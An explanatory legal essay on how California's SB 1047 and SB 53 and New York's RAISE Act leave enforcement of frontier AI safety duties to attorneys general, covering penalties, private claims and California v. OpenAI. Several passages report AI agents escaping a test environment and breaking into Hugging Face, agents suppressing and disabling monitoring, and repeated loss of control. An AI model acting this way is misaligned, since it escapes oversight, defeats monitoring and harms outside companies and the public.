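# Attorney General Enforcement in the California and New York Frontier AI Safety Bills

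## The three bills and the two ways to enforce a safety duty

Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have written three bills that set safety duties for companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models, often called frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bills' requirements differ considerably, but all three leave enforcement of the safety duties to public authorities, chiefly the state attorney general, the state's top lawyer.

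None of the three bills lets an injured person sue for a violation of those duties. SB 1047 gave the attorney general a right to sue and contained no clause giving one to the people harmed. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, money a court orders a violator to pay to the state, in an action "brought only by the Attorney General". The RAISE Act expressly disclaims any private right of action, a right under a statute for a private person to sue over violations of it.

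The victims of an AI disaster could still sue the developer.

### The bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It could also cover a company that spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model, which means training it further with new data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that both houses passed, required a developer to write a safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, before training began, and to follow it as written. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable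 risk of such harm.

Earlier drafts would have set up a new state division to oversee developers. Late amendments moved oversight and enforcement to the attorney general instead, according to Kohler (2024) in *All Eyes on Sacramento*. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's legislative tracker page, *California Senate Bill 1047*.

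Wiener came back in 2025 with SB 53. A press release from that July, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gives the origin of much of its final content: the recommendations of an expert working group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. (Wiener has since won a seat in Congress, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.)

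SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but puts its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon or evades its developer's control. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report when they deploy a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The full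 text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025*.

SB 53, Wiener's second bill, dropped much of SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the mandatory shutdown capability, the duties that began before training, and the yearly outside audits among the omitted provisions. SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and this change matters most for a later lawsuit. SB 1047 would have set, at least in general terms, how careful a developer had to be, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to write down how careful it will be and then keep to that.

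New York's RAISE Act started closer to SB 1047 and ended closer to SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. The June text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required these developers to have a safety and security protocol, and it barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

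Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, the day its sponsors announced the signing in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). She signed on the condition that the bill be changed through a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that a New York governor can negotiate in exchange for signing. In her signing memorandum, she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her opening offer copied the California law almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in.

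The follow-up bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law in March 2026 and replaces the June text with a new article. Large frontier developers, now defined by the same $500 million revenue threshold as in California, must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The law still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. For example, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, and the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That is fair for the paperwork, but the new law drops the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

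Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws.

### A boiler, a neighbour and two kinds of lawsuit

An example from outside AI makes the legal ideas easier to see. Suppose a state passes a Boiler Act that requires every factory owner to have the boiler inspected once a year. The attorney general may seek a civil penalty of up to $20,000 from an owner who does not. One owner skips the inspection. The boiler bursts, and a piece of it goes through the neighbour's wall and breaks her leg. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $150,000.

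The attorney general can sue the owner under the Act. This is public enforcement, in which a government body goes to court to enforce a statute. The attorney general has to prove little more than that the owner skipped the inspection. If the court orders the full penalty, the state receives $20,000 and the neighbour receives nothing. The broken leg may affect the size of the penalty, but the attorney general could have won one even if the boiler had run safely for another thirty years, because the owner broke the law on the day the inspection fell overdue. The attorney general could also decide not to sue, for example because the office is short of staff or has worse offenders to pursue, and the neighbour would have no say.

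The neighbour wants damages, meaning money that a court orders a defendant to pay to the person harmed. She might get them in two ways.

One way is to sue under the Boiler Act itself. However plain the violation, she can do this only if the Act creates a private right of action, for instance in a clause allowing anyone injured by a violation to bring a claim. If it does, she only has to show that the owner broke the inspection rule and that she was hurt because of it. She doesn't have to prove that yearly inspections are a sensible precaution, because the legislature has already decided that they are.

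The other way is an ordinary negligence claim, which is a claim that someone owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. It comes from the general law of injuries and doesn't depend on a statute about boilers. The neighbour has to prove each part, and the hard part is often the failure to take reasonable care. The court has to settle on a standard of care, which is the level of caution it requires of the defendant. A jury could accept her expert's testimony that careful owners inspect every year, or the owner's expert's testimony that every three years is normal in the trade and that this boiler looked sound.

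The neighbour's lawyer may argue that there is no need for competing expert testimony, because the Boiler Act already sets the interval at one year and the owner ignored it. This argument relies on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish a failure of reasonable care, or can raise a presumption of one that the defendant must rebut. Courts do not apply the rule to every statute or every injury, but where they do, the neighbour has much less to prove on the hardest part of her case.

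She still has to prove the rest of her case, including that the skipped inspection caused her injury. If the boiler burst because a truck ran into it, an inspection would not have prevented the injury, so she could not recover damages for the skipped inspection. The attorney general could still collect the penalty.

A claim that relies on negligence per se is still a negligence claim. The neighbour is suing over her leg, not to enforce the Boiler Act, and she uses the Act as part of her proof that the owner was careless. If the Act said it created no private right of action, she could not sue under the Act, but she could still sue for negligence. Lawyers can disagree about whether that sentence should also affect her use of the Act as proof. To stop her from suing at all, the legislature would have to write a different provision, such as one making factory owners immune from claims over boiler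 accidents.

### The same distinction in the AI bills

The three AI bills preserve existing claims and contain no immunity clause of that sort. SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act provide that their duties are cumulative with duties under other law and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Because negligence is existing law in both states, a person injured by an AI model keeps whatever negligence claim she would have had without the statute. That claim may be weak, since she would have to trace her injury to something the developer did or failed to do, perhaps through the acts of a criminal who misused the model. But that difficulty comes from negligence law and the facts of her case, not from the bills.

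Penalties go to the state. SB 1047 would have directed them into a state fund for law enforcement. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court for monetary damages, but it did not specify where those would go. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act give the attorney general a claim for penalties and do not mention damages. After an accident, the attorney general of either state could therefore win the largest penalty available, and the injured would receive none of it.

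SB 53 gives victims no private claim, but it does give one to some employees. An employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents may sue if the company retaliates against her for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act. If she wins, the court may award her attorney's fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. SB 1047 would have let an employee ask a court for an injunction to stop the retaliation. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster points out.

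Legislatures also divide enforcement this way outside AI, sometimes within one statute. In March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment to a New York consumer protection law, the FAIR Business Practices Act. Under that law, both consumers and the attorney general may sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general may sue over unfair or abusive ones, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026).

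An injured person in California or New York cannot sue for a violation of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but she can sue for negligence and try to use the violation as evidence. Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to run a certain test before every release, skips the test, and the model then helps someone carry out an attack. The attorney general could seek a penalty for the broken promise. To win a negligence claim, the victims would have to persuade a court that skipping the test was also a failure of reasonable care, and that the test would have prevented the harm.

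## What the attorneys general can sue for, and the first tests

How much an attorney general could win over that skipped test depends on the state and, in New York, on the version of the law. The table gives the maximum penalties against developers and lists the RAISE Act twice, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 and as it stands after the March 2026 chapter amendment.

| Law | Who sues | Over what | Maximum penalty |
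|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attorney general | Violations that cause injury, property damage or theft, or that imminently threaten public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model; 30% for a later violation |
| SB 53 | Attorney general only | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework | $1 million per violation |
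| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Attorney general | Breaches of the developer's safety duties | $10 million; $30 million for a later violation |
| RAISE Act, amended | Attorney general | Breaches of the framework, disclosure and reporting duties | $1 million; $3 million for a later violation |

### SB 1047: a share of the training bill

SB 1047 tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a $100 million training run, roughly the smallest the bill covered, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion run, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The maximum would have risen as developers spent more on training, without legislators having to raise it.

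The attorney general could have sought this penalty only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A developer that released a model without running a test its safety and security protocol required would have broken the law. But if nothing happened, the attorney general would probably have had no claim to the penalty.

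The bill put no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, so the attorney general could have asked a judge to make the developer run the test before any harm occurred. After harm, the attorney general could have sought the penalty, legal fees and damages, including punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct.

The drafters also expected some developers to try to avoid paying, so the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers. Courts could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately arranged their corporate structure to escape liability.

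### SB 53: four violations and a fixed cap

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer owes a penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send the state a document that the Act requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its frontier AI framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
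- fails to comply with its own framework.

A statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 doesn't require harm, so the attorney general could sue over the skipped test on the day the company released the model. SB 1047 would not have allowed a suit for a penalty at that point unless the release itself was an imminent threat. In that respect SB 53, though the weaker law, is easier to enforce. But the attorney general can get only a penalty. The enforcement section doesn't mention injunctions, so it gives a judge no express power to order the company to run the test.

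The cap is also low for companies of this size. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue. It is 1 percent of the cost of the $100 million training run, while SB 1047 would have allowed 10 percent for a first violation.

The size of a penalty may therefore depend heavily on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company skips the same promised test on three models, the attorney general can argue for three violations and the company for one.

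The penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers. They still have reporting duties and are barred from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no penalty if they violate either requirement.

The Act's closing sections preserve other remedies and override any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies work, therefore could not pass an ordinance giving its residents the right to sue that the state left out. The Act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

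An employee who suffers retaliation for a report has stronger remedies than the attorney general, at least on paper. While her case is pending, she can ask a court for a temporary order against the company. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company may still discipline or dismiss her for something unrelated. She can also take her report directly to the attorney general, who may have no other way to learn that the company broke a promise in its framework.

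### The RAISE Act: the same figures, then a tenth of them

New York's June 2025 penalties match the amounts SB 1047's formula gives for a $100 million training run. The penalty clause, in the New York General Business Law's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. It also allowed injunctions and declaratory relief, which is a judge's ruling on what the law requires. Because the clause did not require harm, the attorney general could have sought both the full penalty and a court order before anyone was hurt, which would have made it the strongest enforcement clause of the four.

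The chapter amendment cut both of New York's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. California's SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, even if the company has broken the law before.

The denial of a private right of action survived the amendment.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53's duties began to apply, an AI watchdog became the first outside group to accuse a company of breaking them. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without keeping to its own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also argued that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

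That argument is awkward for OpenAI, which wrote the framework, but it may still be a good one. SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to comply with its framework, so a court has to decide what the framework requires, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the company should promise less next time, or use looser wording. SB 53 discourages this slightly by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

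Nolan described the possible exposure as millions of dollars in fines. At $1 million per violation, that would take at least two violations.

The watchdog group could not take the dispute to court under SB 53. It could complain to the attorney general, who could decide whether to investigate, but the state would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Act gives the public one formal channel, which lets anyone report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. A broken framework promise is also not by itself a critical safety incident.

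Outside groups can find some of the evidence by comparing a large developer's published framework with the report it must publish alongside each new model. They cannot see the incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law.

### Hugging Face and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. The state's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although an AI system attacking another company outside its developer's control sounds like the kind of event an incident-reporting law is meant to cover.

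The definition of a critical safety incident makes that position easy to understand. Loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Press accounts of the intrusion describe no injuries. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but the intrusion would have qualified only if it reached the Act's threshold of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A fall in a company's value does not count toward the $1 billion.

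The remaining event on the list does not require anyone to be hurt. A developer must report a frontier model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A later disclosure seems to come closer to this definition than the break-in does. In October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But an agent can disable monitoring without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

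Wiener blames the narrowing of the law and, in Pho's account, thinks Newsom should have gone with the original draft. The text of SB 1047 gives him some support on this incident. It would have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if a model autonomously did something no user had asked for, provided that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Breaking into another company's systems fits the first condition well. OpenAI could have contested the second, but SB 1047 did not require an injury to occur before a developer had to report.

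The threshold determines only whether OpenAI had to file a report. A large developer's framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised safeguards in its framework but did not apply them during testing, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if the intrusion was not a reportable incident. The same is true of a misleading public statement about those safeguards.

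### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its affiliate, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court.

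The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two parts of California law, both much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Classic examples are polluted water and blocked roads. Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

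The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight but didn't follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. The figure of more than 80 is probably the hardest for OpenAI to dispute, if the complaint reports the admission accurately.

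The allegations in *California v. OpenAI* about broken policies and misleading assurances closely resemble two of SB 53's four violations, but SB 53 appears in neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction. The Digital Compliance Bureau, a compliance firm, describes the suit as an Unfair Competition Law case, not one under an AI statute.

SB 53 could still play a role. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so the state could rely on a breach of SB 53 without bringing a separate claim under it. But the state may not need to, because it can also try to show that the practices were unfair or fraudulent, which does not require proving a breach of the framework or a reportable incident.

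The older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works, as the state wants, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a penalty. A court can issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and it can order a defendant to abate (end) a nuisance under nuisance law. Boone reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. An order to fix the testing environment would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than one or even several $1 million penalties.

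The Digital Compliance Bureau puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation against each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But if a court counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, a company with millions of users could quickly pass that number.

It is less clear that any of the money would reach a victim. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) lists monetary damages among the things the state wants, but the caption does not mention them.

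OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The argument about other labs may not help OpenAI much in court, because foreseeability is central to the state's case and a danger that every major lab had identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

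The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office had to seek the information itself partly because SB 53 sets such a high threshold for critical safety incidents. If the events had met that threshold, OpenAI would have had to report each one within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

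Other plaintiffs are also using general law. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, according to Boone. Four days before Bonta filed, four private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They seek an injunction because only public officials can collect civil penalties under that statute. It is less clear whether private plaintiffs can also use SB 53's duties.

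### New York from January 2027

New York's attorney general cannot bring a comparable case under the RAISE Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before then, she could try suing over unfair or abusive practices under the existing FAIR Business Practices Act, much as Bonta has used California's Unfair Competition Law.

The amended RAISE Act also adds a second public enforcer, which California does not have. It sets up a frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, and lets the department itself penalize developers over the filings they owe that office. A developer that neglects those filings could therefore face a penalty even if the attorney general decides not to sue.

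## Why the drafters left out private claims

No sponsor of SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act seems to have explained on record why injured people should not be able to sue under the bill. The sponsors did explain many of their other choices, including why they dropped a planned regulator and cut penalties. Based on those explanations, a reasonable guess is that a private right of action would have lost the bills support they needed.

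### What the sponsors did explain

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, devotes about one of its 38 pages to enforcement. It covers the attorney general's suits, the penalties and whistleblower protection. It does not discuss private suits, although elsewhere it quotes the advocacy group TechEquity, whose principles call for both regulators and private individuals to be able to hold AI companies accountable.

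The drafters had considered the victims. At that stage the attorney general could have sought damages for "persons aggrieved", so a court would have known whom the money was for. The planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would also have proposed model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a dangerous model had injured. That task makes sense only if the drafters expected such people to sue under general law, so they probably left out private claims deliberately.

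The bill's defenders came closest to stating a reason. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that Ari Kagan, a consultant working with Wiener, told a town hall that the bill had "extremely light-touch enforcement" because only the attorney general could pursue penalties. Wiener made the same point to investors. Because both men were reassuring an anxious industry, their remarks only suggest why they chose the limit.

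Other California bills make the guess more plausible. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), dropped its opposition to a ban on two rat poisons after amendments removed a private right of action. In August 2026, lawmakers removed private suits from part of an antitrust bill and left enforcement to public prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action from Proposed Antitrust Single-Firm Conduct* (2026). Wiener may have hoped for a similar result, but CalChamber still opposed his bill.

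### The objection to any lawsuits at all

CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, told an Assembly hearing in June 2024 that SB 1047 would still expose the state's AI developers to serious risk, if only because of "the downstream liability", meaning liability for what others do with a model after its release. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

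The objection is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned of a "chilling effect" on investment and small businesses.

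More than 140 companies signed a letter against the bill organized by the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The venture capital trade group NVCA (2024) also raised concerns about criminal liability and "exceedingly ambiguous" standards. Brice's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (2024) reports that OpenAI came out against the bill in August, wanted Congress to regulate AI instead, and suggested that companies would leave the state.

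Wiener answered most of this in an open letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The claim that developers could go to jail rested on a clause about perjury, which requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. Moving to Texas would not have exempted a company, because the bill covered any developer doing business in California. The duty to be able to shut down a model applied only while the developer still controlled it.

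Wiener's answer on liability was weaker, and his critics seem to have described the bill more accurately than he did. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Three weeks later Anthropic complained that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred, and in August Wiener amended the bill to restrict those penalties.

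At the June hearing, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm would come from waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener replied that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media, and called the result on privacy a "complete disaster".

### Anthropic's alternative

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered to support SB 1047 if legislators rewrote much of it. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the company agreed that developers lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks but objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning suits by the state over the quality of a company's precautions before any harm had occurred.

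Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product launch. A state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong tests, and developers would then spend their time on those.

The company proposed three rules instead:

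- Developers of the largest models must publish a safety plan, but the state does not dictate its contents.
- Before any harm, the state mainly enforces honesty: companies must publish the plan and must not misrepresent whether they follow it.
- After a catastrophe, a developer shares liability if its plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed, even if someone else misused the model.

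Anthropic called the third rule the core of the proposal. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to look for precautions that work, including ones no regulator has thought of. A company that doubts the risks could skip the precautions, but it would risk having to pay for a disaster.

This kind of deterrence is limited for disasters on the scale the bill addressed, because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra. Anthropic did not ask for a private right of action or specify who would bring the claims, though it described the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing injury law.

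### The August amendments

Wiener accepted much of the list. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome in SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Before harm, allow enforcement only over missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk; injunctions still available |
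| Count the quality of the safety plan when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over its main tasks, and an oversight board grew from five members to nine |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing rules | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | Rejected |
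| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Rejected |

The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Under the old wording, a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The amended bill instead required it to be as careful as a reasonable person in its position, which is the ordinary test in negligence law.

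Wiener gave the industry more on penalties than Anthropic had requested. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that published no plan or lied about following it, whether or not anyone was in danger. After the amendments, the state could not have collected a penalty for either violation without harm or an imminent threat.

A critic in Tech Policy Press overstated the changes to the bill by concluding that lobbying had forced Wiener to "effectively erase" its enforcement mechanisms. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction before harm occurred and a penalty over an imminent threat. Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a severe budget deficit.

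Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company still worried about overly broad enforcement. Eight members of Congress urged him to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

### The veto and the turn to disclosure

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom did not cite liability as a reason. The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), another staff analysis, quotes the message at length. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.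 He did not object to penalties themselves, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Newsom then convened the expert working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report concentrated on disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent evaluation. The group cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking caused cancer. It argued that AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should first make them share that knowledge.

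The report mentions lawsuits in a passage about outside verification. It says that companies that could show they followed best practices might reduce their liability "compared to the uncertainties of purely reactive litigation". The July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes this in support of independent audits. The passage presents fewer lawsuits as a benefit to developers and does not propose new ones.

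Wiener adopted this emphasis on disclosure, telling a committee that SB 53 created no new liability for harms and was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. This is the clearest statement any sponsor made on the subject. It may be the whole explanation, since a bill meant to make companies publish information could leave compensating victims to other laws.

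SB 53 still became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In July, Wiener agreed to penalties that rose with the danger a violation created and with whether the company had acted knowingly. Companies would have had 30 days to fix the mildest violations before facing a penalty. By September, legislators had dropped the tiers, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed the independent audits, and narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The committee's staff said these changes were made to address opposition concerns.

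CalChamber and two technology trade groups still objected, calling $1 million excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asking for at least 60 days to correct any violation. The penalty depends on severity and $1 million is the maximum, so a court could impose far less for a late form.

Anthropic understandably supported SB 53. Its core duties are close to the first two rules the company proposed in 2024, but the bill omits the third, liability after a catastrophe. Developers got the flexibility Anthropic had wanted without the new liability that was supposed to justify it.

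In New York, Hochul's documented complaint was that the bill's obligations were not specific enough, and her negotiation lowered the maximum penalty for a first violation to California's level. The ban on private suits did not come from that negotiation, since the legislature had already passed it in June 2025.

### A chatbot law that lets users sue

Newsom was willing to allow private claims over some AI products. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which are programs that simulate a friend or partner. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine when a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

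The difference in subject probably explains much of why SB 243 allows private claims and the frontier bills do not. A chatbot's user is easy to identify, and families had already sued over teenagers' deaths. A catastrophe could have thousands of victims, who might never have used the model. They could be expected to have difficulty proving what caused their injuries, but that does not by itself justify denying a claim to those who can prove it, and SB 243 shows that legislators knew how to write one.

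### Is one enforcer enough?

Leaving enforcement of a safety law to the attorney general lets a single office take a consistent position on what a vague duty means and choose its cases accordingly. With private suits, that meaning would develop through whichever cases plaintiffs chose to bring. Consistency matters for SB 53 because every large developer writes its own framework in its own terms.

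Public enforcement also avoids opportunistic suits. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, by the law firm Wiley, describes an "onslaught" of certain private claims under California's wiretapping law, which lets individuals sue. Legislators have moved to curb these claims. SB 53 would be vulnerable to similar suits if anyone could collect a fixed sum for a late report that hurt nobody. Allowing only people injured by a violation to sue would prevent most of these suits, so this is an argument against a badly drafted private right more than against private rights in general.

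Attorneys general also have an advantage in handling confidential information. Whistleblowers can go straight to the attorney general, whose office can handle trade secrets and security flaws without publishing them. Private plaintiffs can also obtain secret documents under a judge's protective order, but usually only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. The attorney general's advantage is easy to exaggerate, since Bonta had subpoena power over OpenAI and still complained of receiving blog posts and redacted messages.

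One argument against relying only on the attorney general is that the office also has to deal with fraud, pollution and antitrust, and a long technical dispute with a frontier developer could occupy a team of its lawyers for years. If the most the state can win is $1 million per violation, the suit may cost more than it brings in. Private lawyers who work for a share of the damages would have a reason to take a case with many injured clients, which is the kind an AI catastrophe would produce.

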